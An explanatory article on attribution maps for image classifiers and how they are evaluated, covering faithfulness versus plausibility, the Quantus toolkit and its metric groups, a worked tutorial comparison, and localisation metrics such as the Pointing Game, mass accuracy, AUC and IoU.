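# Scoring attribution methods: localisation metrics, the Quantus toolkit and the reliability of the rankings

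## What is an attribution map, and why is it hard to score one?

An attribution method is a procedure for explaining a single output of a trained machine-learning model. It scores how much each part of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph, contributed to that output. Researchers usually display the scores as a coloured overlay on the image, called an attribution map, heatmap or saliency map. People use these maps to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence. Dozens of methods now exist, they often produce different maps for the same image, and other research tries to score the methods.

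Much of that research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take an image and return a score for each class on a fixed list. An attribution method takes the trained model *f*, an input *x* and a target class *c*, and returns a list of numbers, one per input feature. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines feature attribution in essentially these terms. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gets 50,176 scores. The target class matters because a photograph of a cat beside a dog should produce different maps for "cat" and "dog". Some methods return signed scores, with negative numbers for evidence against the class, while others return only magnitudes.

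### The main families

The simplest methods use the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when a pixel's value changes slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed it for every pixel in one backward pass through the network and kept the largest absolute value across the colour channels. A variant called gradient×input multiplies each gradient by the corresponding input value. In a linear model, the score is the sum of these products plus a constant.

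Gradients mislead where the model's response has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that, so at *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is the only thing the output depends on. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input *x′* (papers call it the baseline, and for images it is often plain black) to the actual input:

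$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Delta_i \int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the value of feature *i* in *x* minus its value in *x′*, and $g_i(t)$ is the gradient for that feature at the point a fraction *t* of the way along the line. With *x′* = 0 in the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½ and $\Delta_i$ is 2, so the feature's score is 1, which is the full change in the output.

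*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a coarser map, using the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer holds a stack of small grids, each recording where a learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid, adds up the grids weighted by these averages, and sets negative values in the sum to zero. In VGG, a standard image network of the time, the map has only 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches over the photograph.

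Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it in proportion to what each supplied, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define LRP by a set of constraints and point out that more than one way of sharing satisfies them. "LRP" therefore refers to a family of maps, which depend on the rule used.

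Occlusion needs no gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In one photograph, when the square hid the dog's face but left a ball visible, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball".

LIME and SHAP also query the model on altered inputs, without using its internals. LIME masks many random combinations of features, records the outputs, and fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to combinations close to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP scores each feature by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in the output when the feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. Sarpong and Commey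 (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, so the software has to approximate the values for images.

### Why the maps look different

Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate this variety with one photograph of a cat and a dog, classified by VGG. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass, gives a finely detailed map, but its map for "tiger cat" is nearly identical to its map for "boxer", the dog's breed. Grad-CAM gives a soft blob that sits on the cat for "tiger cat" and on the dog for "boxer". An occlusion map looks much like the Grad-CAM blob but takes far longer to compute.

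Much of the difference comes from how the methods are built. A 14-by-14 grid is too coarse to show whiskers, and nothing makes a pixel gradient form a blob. Looking at the maps does show that the pixel gradient gives little help in explaining why the network chose "cat" and not "dog", because its maps for the two classes are nearly the same. Looking does not show which details of the cat the network used. Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the two kinds of map together and take the stripes that stand out in the product to be the detail that matters for "tiger cat". They may well be right, but the fine detail in the product comes from the pixel gradient, which barely changes with the class, so the stripes might appear simply because they are strong edges inside the blob. A viewer who knows that tiger cats have stripes will find the picture convincing in either case.

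Even a complete understanding of a network may not show that one map is correct and the others are errors, because methods can disagree on a function simple enough to understand completely. Sundararajan and colleagues use the smaller of two numbers, $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, at the input (1, 3), where the output is 1, with (0, 0) as the reference. They give the scores for Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, and the other rows follow from the definitions.

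| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | effect of a tiny change at (1, 3) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | effect added up along the line from (0, 0) |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | average effect of switching a number on, over both orders |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | loss when that number alone goes to zero |

The function is fully known, and every row is correct. Along the straight line x₁ is always the smaller number, so it gets all the credit. In the Shapley calculation, whichever input is added second raises the output from 0 to 1, and each is added second half the time, so each gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective". Changing the reference input can also change the result, just as changing the method can. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), Sarpong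 and Commey show that Integrated Gradients returns (½, ½) from a reference of (0, 0) and (0, 1) from a reference of (1, 0).

Image attribution methods also differ in what they measure. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes gradients, which show what change would make an image more or less of a car, from LRP, which is meant to show what in the image is evidence of a car. One quantity can be large where the other is small.

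### Nobody has the labels

A classifier is easier to score than an attribution method. People label a set of test images, and the classifier's accuracy is the share of its predictions that match those labels. Scoring an attribution method the same way would require a correct map for every image, showing what the model really used. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) compare the two cases in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* and note that these explanation labels generally do not exist for neural networks. People cannot see how a network with millions of weights used an image as directly as they can see what is in it.

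Infinitely many attribution maps can satisfy the requirement that the scores add up to the model's output, because that requirement is a single equation and a 224-by-224 image has 50,176 unknowns, one for each pixel. Wang and colleagues conclude that finding the best map may be impossible without outside constraints, and attribution methods differ in which constraints they choose.

The missing labels also make errors hard to trace. If a map for "boat" highlights the water, the classifier may have learned to rely on water, or the attribution method may have put the scores in the wrong place. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between faults in the model, faults in the attribution method and artefacts from altering the image, so they derived a method from axioms instead.

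Researchers have found three ways round the problem, each of which swaps the missing label for something they can obtain.

The easiest way to score an attribution map is to compare it with an object mask, the set of pixels or the bounding box that people have marked as the object. Many image datasets already include these masks, and Simonyan and colleagues expected pixels with high gradients to coincide with the object's location. But the model may have used only part of the object, or may also have used pixels outside it. Samek and colleagues illustrate the first possibility with a handwritten "3". A map that covers the whole digit evenly matches the mask perfectly, but it does not explain why the classifier chose "3" over "8", which depends on the strokes missing at the left. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the second with a cabbage butterfly whose map includes the leaf under it,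 which may well have contributed to the prediction.

Another approach is to build a task where the evidence is known. Researchers generate images in which, say, only one shape determines the right answer, train a model until it is almost always correct, and check whether the maps pick out that shape. This comes much closer to a real label, but researchers are still inferring the model's behaviour from the design of the data, and a network can reach high accuracy in a way the designers did not foresee. Hedström and colleagues caution that only perfect knowledge of the model would give true labels.

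The remaining option is to test for properties that a good map should have, without comparing it to a correct map. Deleting the highest-scoring pixels should lower the class score. Adding a little noise to the image should leave the map roughly the same, provided the output also stays roughly the same. Replacing the network's learned weights with random ones should change the map. These tests work on any model and any image without extra annotation, which largely explains their popularity. But someone has to decide which properties matter and how to delete a pixel.

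### Faithful or plausible

These tests involve two ideas of quality. Faithfulness is how well an attribution map reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausibility is how well the map matches what a person would expect to see highlighted.

Suppose a classifier learned the class "cow" from photographs in which nearly every cow stood in a pasture, and it now recognises cows mainly by the grass. Replacing the grass with sand makes the "cow" score collapse, while painting out the cow hardly changes it. One attribution method produces a map with 85% of the attribution on the grass, and another produces a map with 85% on the cow. The grass map is the faithful one, even though the cow map looks right. A metric that measures the share of attribution inside the cow's bounding box gives the grass map 0.15 and the cow map 0.85, which ranks them in the wrong order. A developer who trusted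 the cow map would ship a model that fails to recognise cows on beaches. Wang and colleagues cite a similar model, which told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

If a model really does recognise cows by their bodies, the faithful map is also the plausible one, and scoring against the bounding box favours it. So whether plausibility is a fair stand-in for faithfulness depends on what the model relies on, which is what the map was meant to reveal. Sarpong and Commey make the same objection to localisation metrics in general. Plausibility still matters, because an explanation that makes no sense to its reader is of little use, but a high plausibility score does not establish that a map is faithful.

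### From inspection by eye to numbers

Early papers mostly relied on readers to judge attribution maps by eye. In July 2015 Bach and colleagues presented LRP heatmaps as something a human expert could judge intuitively, though they also tried deleting pixels from simple binary images. Two months later, five of the same six researchers extended that deletion test to colour photographs in the paper by Samek and colleagues. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet asked how to measure heatmap quality objectively.

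Evaluation practice changed slowly after that. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, most commonly one that produced feature scores. A third offered only hand-picked examples, 58% reported some quantitative evaluation, and 22% ran a study with users. The share reporting quantitative evaluation rose only slightly over the period. Among the papers that measured something, 73 measured exactly one property, often plausibility, or agreement with what people already believe. By 2022 there were enough competing metrics to need a library, and Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) collected them in *Quantus*, an open-source toolkit with six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic tests.

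## What does Quantus measure, and how is an evaluation run?

Quantus is a Python library that computes scores for attribution maps. The user supplies the maps, a trained model and some inputs. Quantus has no fixed dataset, fixed model or official table of results, although people sometimes call it a benchmark. Two papers that both report "faithfulness, measured with Quantus" may therefore have used different networks, images and metrics.

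Papers treat Quantus as a common standard largely because earlier evaluations were inconsistent. Hedström and colleagues describe researchers inventing their own tests, with their own parameters and preprocessing, and getting results that sometimes contradicted each other. Shared code removes one source of disagreement. Quantus is also convenient because a basic evaluation takes a few lines of code, and the library accepts maps from any attribution method that produces an array of scores matching the input. By December 2023, Hedström and colleagues had listed uses in climate science, liver imaging, remote sensing and computer security.

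The Quantus paper counts the evaluation metrics in four libraries. Quantus had 27 at the time. Captum, the explanation library for the PyTorch framework, had one for faithfulness and one for robustness. IBM's AIX360 had two for faithfulness, and TorchRay, a library for explaining image networks, had one for localisation. The gap has since narrowed, as the toolkit Xplique now offers faithfulness, complexity and randomisation metrics, according to DEEL's *API* page.

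### The six groups

The library has grown too. The package page, Quantus' *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*, advertises more than 35 metrics and lists 37.

| Group | What it tests | Count in 2023 paper | Count now | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | whether features with high scores affect the output more | 9 | 12 | Faithfulness Correlation, Faithfulness Estimate, Monotonicity (Arya), Monotonicity (Nguyen), Pixel-Flipping, Region Perturbation, Selectivity, Sensitivity-N, IROF, Infidelity, ROAD, Sufficiency |
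| Robustness | whether the map stays stable when the input changes slightly and the output barely moves | 4 | 8 | Local Lipschitz Estimate, Max-Sensitivity, Avg-Sensitivity, Continuity, Consistency, Relative Input Stability, Relative Representation Stability, Relative Output Stability |
| Localisation | whether attribution falls inside a marked region | 6 | 7 | Pointing Game, Attribution Localisation, Top-K Intersection, Relevance Rank Accuracy, Relevance Mass Accuracy, AUC, Focus |
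| Complexity | whether the map uses few features | 3 | 3 | Sparseness, Complexity, Effective Complexity |
| Randomisation | whether the map changes when the model's weights or the explained class become random | 2 | 4 | Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT), Smooth MPRT, Efficient MPRT, Random Logit Test |
| Axiomatic | whether the map has a property laid down in advance | 3 | 3 | Completeness, Non-Sensitivity, Input Invariance |

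The 37 metrics overlap considerably. Region Perturbation is Pixel-Flipping applied to patches instead of single pixels. Going by their one-line descriptions, Attribution Localisation and Relevance Mass Accuracy both measure the share of positive attribution that lies inside the object. Anyone who counts how many metrics a method wins will therefore count some results twice.

Assigning metrics to groups is also a matter of judgement. Sufficiency and Consistency both test whether inputs with similar explanations get the same predicted label, but Quantus puts Sufficiency under faithfulness and Consistency under robustness. Efficient MPRT is in the randomisation group but works by measuring complexity.

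Scores in the same group can also differ in whether higher or lower is better. Hedström and colleagues give a usual direction for each group and tell users to check individual metrics for exceptions. For complexity, lower is usually better, but Quantus marks Sparseness as "higher" because a sparser map is simpler. Faithfulness scores should usually be high, but Infidelity is an average squared error, so a low value is good. Averaging a group's scores without first reversing the exceptions would reward bad maps.

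### One evaluation, step by step

*Tutorial INVICTA Spring School 2024* (Hedström, 2024), a teaching notebook by the toolkit's lead author, shows the whole procedure. It starts with ResNet-18, a standard pretrained image classifier, and a batch of 15 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Each photograph has a class label, which sets the class that the attribution map explains, and an object mask, which only the localisation metrics use.

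Hedström then makes six maps for each photograph. Four come from methods already described: Grad-CAM, the plain gradient (which Quantus calls Saliency), Integrated Gradients and GradientShap, a gradient-based version of SHAP. The fifth comes from FusionGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of both the image and the network's weights. The sixth is a control map of random numbers.

The user then creates a metric and runs it. According to Quantus' *Getting Started* guide, the user chooses the metric's own settings, such as how many noisy copies of an image to test, when creating it, and provides those that concern the model, data or maps when running it. Robustness metrics need the function that makes the maps as well as the finished maps, because they make a new map for every altered image.

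The output is one score per image. For the plain gradient, Sparseness ranged from 0.40 to 0.53 over the 15 photographs, with a mean of 0.46. Quantus can also run many metrics on many methods at once and average the results. It treats each combination of settings as a separate metric, so Max-Sensitivity with 10 noisy copies and with 20 get separate entries.

Hedström picked one metric from each group except the axiomatic one. Max-Sensitivity records the largest change in the map under noise. Faithfulness Correlation compares the scores of randomly chosen pixels with the change in output when the test blacks them out. Relevance Rank Accuracy checks how many of the top-scoring pixels lie in the object mask, and Efficient MPRT checks whether maps become more complex when the network's weights are random. The notebook stores these averages:

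| Map | Max-Sensitivity (lower is better) | Faithfulness Correlation (higher) | Relevance Rank Accuracy (higher) | Sparseness (higher) | Efficient MPRT (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 6.39 | 0.013 | 0.595 | 0.534 | −0.012 |
| Plain gradient | 0.87 | 0.112 | 0.595 | 0.534 | 0.104 |
| GradientShap | 1.82 | 0.123 | 0.595 | 0.534 | 0.031 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.18 | 0.182 | 0.595 | 0.534 | 0.017 |
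| FusionGrad | 1.40 | 0.148 | 0.561 | 0.473 | −0.005 |
| Random numbers | 0.71 | 0.133 | 0.510 | 0.333 | 0.000 |

Hedström concludes that there is "No clear winner". If anything, this is too favourable to the real methods, because the random map ranks first on robustness and third on faithfulness, ahead of three of them.

The robustness result is especially odd because the code draws new random numbers every time, so this map changes completely whenever the image does. The range of the map's values probably explains the score. Two unrelated maps of random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by about 0.71 times the size of either one, which is the score in the table. Unrelated maps with both positive and negative values can easily differ by more.

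The faithfulness column is mostly noise. Each image's score is a correlation over only 10 random draws, so chance alone produces correlations of around ±0.33 for a single image and around ±0.09 for an average over 15 images. The gap between Integrated Gradients and the random map is 0.05, which is smaller than the chance variation in the average.

The localisation and Sparseness columns also look wrong, because four methods have identical scores in each, to more than ten decimal places. Earlier in the same notebook, Hedström computed Sparseness directly and got 0.31 for Grad-CAM, 0.46 for the plain gradient, 0.60 for GradientShap and 0.59 for Integrated Gradients. The most likely explanation is that the large run scored the same set of maps under four names.

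The final ranking also contains a mistake. The notebook takes the absolute value of every score before ranking, which turns Grad-CAM's −0.012 on Efficient MPRT into +0.012. Grad-CAM had the worst score of the six methods on that metric but is ranked fourth.

It would be unfair to treat this classroom demonstration as a research result, but it comes from the person who knows the software best. The tables look normal, so someone who read only the ranks would have no reason to suspect a problem. The random control map reveals the problem in the robustness and faithfulness columns, and Quantus' *User guidelines* recommend including one for this purpose.

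### Settings that change the result

Several ordinary settings can change a score without producing an error. Take a map of four pixels with scores 4, −2, 1 and 0.

Taking absolute values can make the same map look less faithful. Pixel-Flipping removes the highest-scoring pixels first, and the class score should fall if the map is faithful. The −2 pixel is removed last when scores are signed, but second when absolute values are used. Because it is evidence against the class, removing it should raise the class score. By default, Quantus keeps the signs for Pixel-Flipping and drops them for Sparseness.

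Before scoring an attribution map, Quantus often normalises it by dividing every value by the largest one. This turns scores of 4, −2, 1 and 0 into 1, −0.5, 0.25 and 0. The order of the pixels stays the same, so Pixel-Flipping is unaffected. But the sum falls from 3 to 0.75. If the model's output was 3, the original map passes a test of whether the scores sum to the output, and the normalised map fails it.

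A test that "removes" a pixel has to give it a replacement value. Painting the pixels of a black cat black changes the image very little, so a map that correctly highlights the cat may seem to have picked unimportant pixels. Using a blur or random colours would give a different result.

**Patch size and number of steps.** Removing one pixel at a time would take tens of thousands of steps per image, so users remove many pixels per step or stop early. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* removes 224 pixels per step for Pixel-Flipping. For Region Perturbation, it removes patches of 14 by 14 pixels and stops after ten, which tests only the highest-ranked 4% of the image.

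That notebook can also be roughly compared with Hedström's. Both apply Faithfulness Correlation to Integrated Gradients maps for ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs, and both replace 224 pixels at a time with black. Hedström used absolute values and 10 draws per image and got an average of 0.18, the best of her six maps. The other notebook kept the signs and used 100 draws. Its 20 scores range from −0.22 to 0.22 and average −0.02, which is about what a map with no relation to the model would get. The photographs may differ too, so we can't trace the gap to any one setting. A reader who saw only the names of the metric, attribution method and model would expect the two averages to agree.

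Hedström and colleagues made the same point when they launched the library. They demonstrate Quantus on ImageNet with four gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, GradientShap and FusionGrad. They first show the maps side by side to argue that looking is often not enough to choose between them, and then compare the methods on several criteria. Finally, they vary how a faithfulness test replaces pixels to show how this affects the ranking. They present the results in a figure and do not name a best method in the text.

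The Quantus paper calls this sensitivity well known in practice but "not yet publicly recognised". To address it, Quantus prints a warning whenever a user creates a metric, naming the settings that matter most for that metric. Users can switch the warnings off, and the 2024 tutorial does so for all five metrics in its main comparison.

Scores can also depend on the version of Quantus, so a score from an early release may not be reproducible with a current one. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus* records that version 0.3.0 changed the default normalisation because the old one treated positive and negative scores differently. Version 0.3.2 corrected how IROF, a faithfulness metric, accumulates the regions it removes, and 0.4.2 fixed an issue in Max-Sensitivity.

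A metric in Quantus may also differ from its original definition, because its inventors have not checked the implementation. According to the guidelines, differences are to be expected because many of the original papers came without code, and some left out the parameter settings or even the mathematical definition.

### The state of the project, and two uses from 2026

Version 0.6.0, released in mid-2025, was still the latest in October 2026. Its main improvement is that several faithfulness metrics now process images in batches, which makes them about 12 times faster. Development has been fairly slow. According to the public record of Hedström and colleagues' repository, five people made 39 changes to the code in the year to about mid-2025, out of some 1,500 since the project began. Good First Issue's *understandable-machine-intelligence-lab/Quantus* page, updated in December 2025, lists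 58 open issues and a last change on 21 July 2025.

Quantus handles images, tables and time series, though not every metric works on all three. Its support for text is limited. The package page still describes text as "next up", and the documentation for Sparseness doesn't list text as supported data. Release 0.6.0 added initial support for models from Hugging Face, the main public library of language models, but only for sequence classification, in which a model labels a text, for example by marking a film review "positive" or "negative". The release notes mention no support for models that write text, such as those behind chatbots. Anyone who wants to score attributions for a chatbot's answer would have to adapt the metrics themselves.

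Hedström and colleagues warn that there is "no one-size-fits-all metric for all tasks", and that users have to choose one to suit the application, data, model and audience. Two papers from 2026 show what this choice involves.

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) used Quantus to score LIME, Kernel SHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) and Feature Ablation (occlusion for tables) on 32 datasets. They chose Quantus for its range of metrics and because it accepts any list of feature scores, but they used only three of its six groups of metrics. Localisation makes little sense for a table, which has no regions to locate, and they judged the axiomatic and randomisation tests a poor fit for their methods and models. Quantus' version of Selectivity requires images, so they reshaped each row into an image with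 one pixel per feature.

The two faithfulness metrics Pereira and colleagues picked gave very different results. For mid-performing models, on inputs that every model classified correctly, the mean Faithfulness Estimate was 0.91 for Feature Ablation, 0.45 for Kernel SHAP and 0.20 for LIME. On Selectivity, where lower is better, the same three methods scored 0.49, 0.50 and 0.50. Pereira and colleagues suspect that Feature Ablation does so well on the first metric because the method and the metric both replace features and measure the change in output. That seems right, and it means the 0.91 partly reflects this similarity. They consider Selectivity the fairer comparison, and it hardly separates the methods.

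In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) propose a method that splits a network's prediction into a contribution from each feature. They use two metrics from Quantus, Sparseness and Faithfulness Correlation, but apply the latter only to tabular data. For coarse image maps like Grad-CAM's, they delete whole regions instead, because they consider changing scattered pixels a poor test of a map without pixel-level detail. The same mismatch may have contributed to Grad-CAM ranking last on faithfulness in Hedström's notebook, where the test blacked out 224 scattered pixels at a time.

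## How is an attribution map scored against an object's position?

A localisation metric scores an attribution map against an object mask, giving a higher score when more of the attribution falls on the object. It uses the original image, with nothing deleted or blurred, but does not test whether the model relied on the object. Six of the seven localisation metrics in Quantus compare a map with a mask, and the seventh, Focus, uses mosaics of several images.

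The six metrics differ mainly in how much of the map they use. The Pointing Game uses only the highest-scoring pixel, while the others use the amounts of attribution or the order of the pixels. Researchers also use a measure from object detection, which requires turning the map into an outline first. In the formulas, $a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ after the software has merged the colour channels and dealt with negative values, $M$ is the set of pixels in the mask, $|M|$ is the number of pixels in that set, and $N$ is the number of pixels in the image.

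### The highest-scoring pixel

In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the Pointing Game to compare their own attribution method with earlier ones. For every class of object in an image, they made the map for that class and found its highest-scoring pixel. The pixel counts as a hit if it lies on any object of that class, and as a miss otherwise. The accuracy for a class is

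$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

and the final score is the average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The true labels decide which maps to make, so an object that the classifier failed to recognise still gets a map and a score.

Zhang and colleagues used everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 (4,952 test images with bounding boxes) and COCO (40,137 validation images with an outline of each object). They also reported results on a "difficult" subset, because the game is trivial when one object fills the picture. In this subset, objects of the target class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

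The original protocol adds a 15-pixel margin around every marked region. One method in the comparison produced maps only 7 cells across on the shorter side. When such a map is stretched over an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 pixels, so the margin allows an error of about half a cell. The margin helps small objects most, because it enlarges a box of 20 by 20 pixels to 50 by 50, more than six times the area.

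### The share of attribution inside the mask

The Pointing Game ignores every pixel but one. A common alternative adds up the scores inside the mask and divides by the total:

$$\mathrm{Mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i}$$

This quantity has at least three names. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) calls it Relevance Mass Accuracy. Quantus also offers it as Attribution Localisation. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) calls it the "energy-based pointing game", although the metric doesn't pick out a single point.

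The three metrics give the same number when the map has no negative values and the mask is the same. In practice, researchers treat negative scores differently and use different masks. Rao and colleagues drop negative scores and use bounding boxes. *Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026), which proposes new variants of LRP and scores them with Quantus, computes Attribution Localisation from absolute values and uses pixel outlines. A bounding box also contains background, so attribution on the grass between a cow's legs counts as attribution on the cow.

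### The order of the pixels

Two more metrics use only the ranking of the pixels. Let $T_k$ be the set of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels. Then

$$\text{Top-}k = \frac{|T_k \cap M|}{k}, \qquad \mathrm{Rank} = \frac{|T_{|M|} \cap M|}{|M|}$$

The first is Top-K Intersection and the second is Relevance Rank Accuracy, which Arras and colleagues introduced alongside the mass version. Rank accuracy is Top-K Intersection with *k* set to the size of the mask. The Pointing Game without its margin is Top-K Intersection with *k* = 1. A fixed *k* limits the maximum score for objects smaller than *k* pixels. *Playing the Network Backward* uses *k* = 1,000, so even a perfect map can score no more than 0.5 on an object of 500 pixels.

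AUC, the area under the ROC curve, uses the whole ranking. It equals the probability that a random pixel inside the mask outscores a random pixel outside it, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|M|\,(N-|M|)} \sum_{i \in M} \sum_{j \notin M} \left( [a_i > a_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}[a_i = a_j] \right)$$

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not.

### The outline

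Intersection over union (IoU) comes from object detection and segmentation. The user chooses a threshold $\tau$, keeps the set $A_\tau$ of pixels that score at least that fraction of the map's maximum, and compares the result with the mask:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(\tau) = \frac{|A_\tau \cap M|}{|A_\tau \cup M|}$$

InterpretDL, a toolkit for explaining models, computes precision, recall and their combination, F1, at a threshold of this kind. F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so it ranks maps of the same image in the same order as IoU.

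A high IoU requires the map to fill the whole object. Arras and colleagues criticise this requirement because a classifier may use only part of an object. They designed their two metrics so that attribution does not have to match the object's boundary.

### Two maps on a 4-by-4 image

Suppose an image has 16 pixels and the object mask covers four of them. In map A, the mask pixels have values of 6, 3, 3 and 0, and the pixels outside the mask have one 4, four 1s and seven zeros. In map B, the mask pixels have values of 4, 4, 4 and 3, and the pixels outside have one 5 and eleven zeros. The values in each map add up to 20.

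| Metric | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game, no margin | hit | miss |
| Mass accuracy | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Top-K Intersection, *k* = 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| IoU at 0.3 of the maximum | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| IoU at 0.9 of the maximum | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Map A's highest score, 6, is inside the mask, and map B's highest, 5, is outside. For mass accuracy, A has 12 of its 20 units of attribution inside the mask and B has 15 of 20. Three of the top four pixels are inside in each map, where the top four scores are 6, 4, 3 and 3 in A and 5, 4, 4 and 4 in B. AUC compares each of the 4 inside pixels with each of the 12 outside pixels, which makes 48 pairs. In A, the inside pixel scores higher in 34 pairs and ties in 7, which gives 37.5 out of 48 when each tie counts as half. In B, the inside pixel scores higher in 44 pairs.

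The Pointing Game uses only the highest-scoring pixel. In map B that pixel lies outside the mask, so B counts as a miss, although most people would probably call it the better map because it covers the whole object and has only that one pixel in the wrong place. If the pixel is right beside the mask, a margin of one pixel turns the miss into a hit.

Real methods can swap ranks in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of Excitation Backprop, which passes a signal back from the class score through positive weights only. The contrastive version also subtracts the map for "not this class". With the image network GoogleNet, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the Pointing Game on VOC, and the plain version scored 79.3%. On a second task, they thresholded each map, drew the tightest box around what was left, and counted an error if the box's IoU with the true box was below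 0.5. The contrastive version failed on 57.0% of ImageNet images and the plain version on 38.7%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to point at the object but not to draw a box around it.

### Choosing the threshold

Maps A and B swap ranks on IoU when the threshold moves from 0.3 to 0.9. In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Aksoy (2025) measured this effect on 500 images of skin lesions, using lesion outlines as masks. The model was a ResNet-18 trained to separate melanoma from other lesions. The seven attribution methods included four variants of Integrated Gradients and XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions. The table shows results for five of the seven.

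| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | AUC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Plain Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth of the seven methods at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. Its score is the same at all three thresholds, which suggests that its maps contained only two values. The other methods' scores fall below LIME's as a higher threshold shrinks their outlines.

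Aksoy's abstract misleadingly describes threshold choice as altering rankings by over 200 percentage points. The largest figure comes from plain Integrated Gradients, whose AUC-IoU is 203% higher than its IoU at 0.7. This compares two scores for the same method, which ranks last at all three thresholds. LIME's rise from fourth to first is better evidence that threshold choice affects rankings.

Aksoy proposes AUC-IoU, the area under the curve of IoU against the threshold, from 0.05 to 0.95. Because that range is 0.9 wide, the highest possible score is 0.9, and LIME's constant IoU of 0.157 becomes 0.141. AUC-IoU removes the need to pick a single threshold, but the result still depends on how the map's values are spaced. Squaring every score in maps A and B leaves the order of the pixels unchanged but lowers the average IoU over all thresholds from 0.37 to 0.32 for A and from 0.60 to 0.46 for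 B. The ordinary AUC would not change, since it depends only on the order.

Zhang et al. and Rao et al. instead tune the threshold on separate images. Zhang et al. do this for each method, so each gets a threshold that suits it. But a user without masks could not find that threshold.

### Large objects and central objects

A map with the same score at every pixel contains no information about the image. Its mass accuracy is still $|M|/N$, the mask's share of the image, which is 0.25 in the 4-by-4 example. If the object fills 60% of the image, the uniform map scores 0.60. Its IoU is also $|M|/N$, because the whole image passes any threshold. A mass accuracy of 0.60 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the masks.

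Each lesion in Aksoy's "large" group covers at least 14% of its image, so a map that marked the entire image would get an AUC-IoU of at least 0.13 on that group. Three of the seven methods, all variants of Integrated Gradients, scored lower (0.121, 0.096 and 0.087). The comparison did not include a uniform control map, which would have shown that these three did worse than marking the whole image.

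Lesion size also changes the order of the methods. Blur IG, a variant that uses blurred copies of the image, scored 0.096 on both small and large lesions, but fell from second place on the small ones to sixth on the large ones because the other methods improved. Grad-CAM rose from sixth place on small lesions, with a score of 0.046, to third on large ones, with 0.171. An overall ranking therefore depends partly on the mix of sizes, and 207 of the 500 lesions were large.

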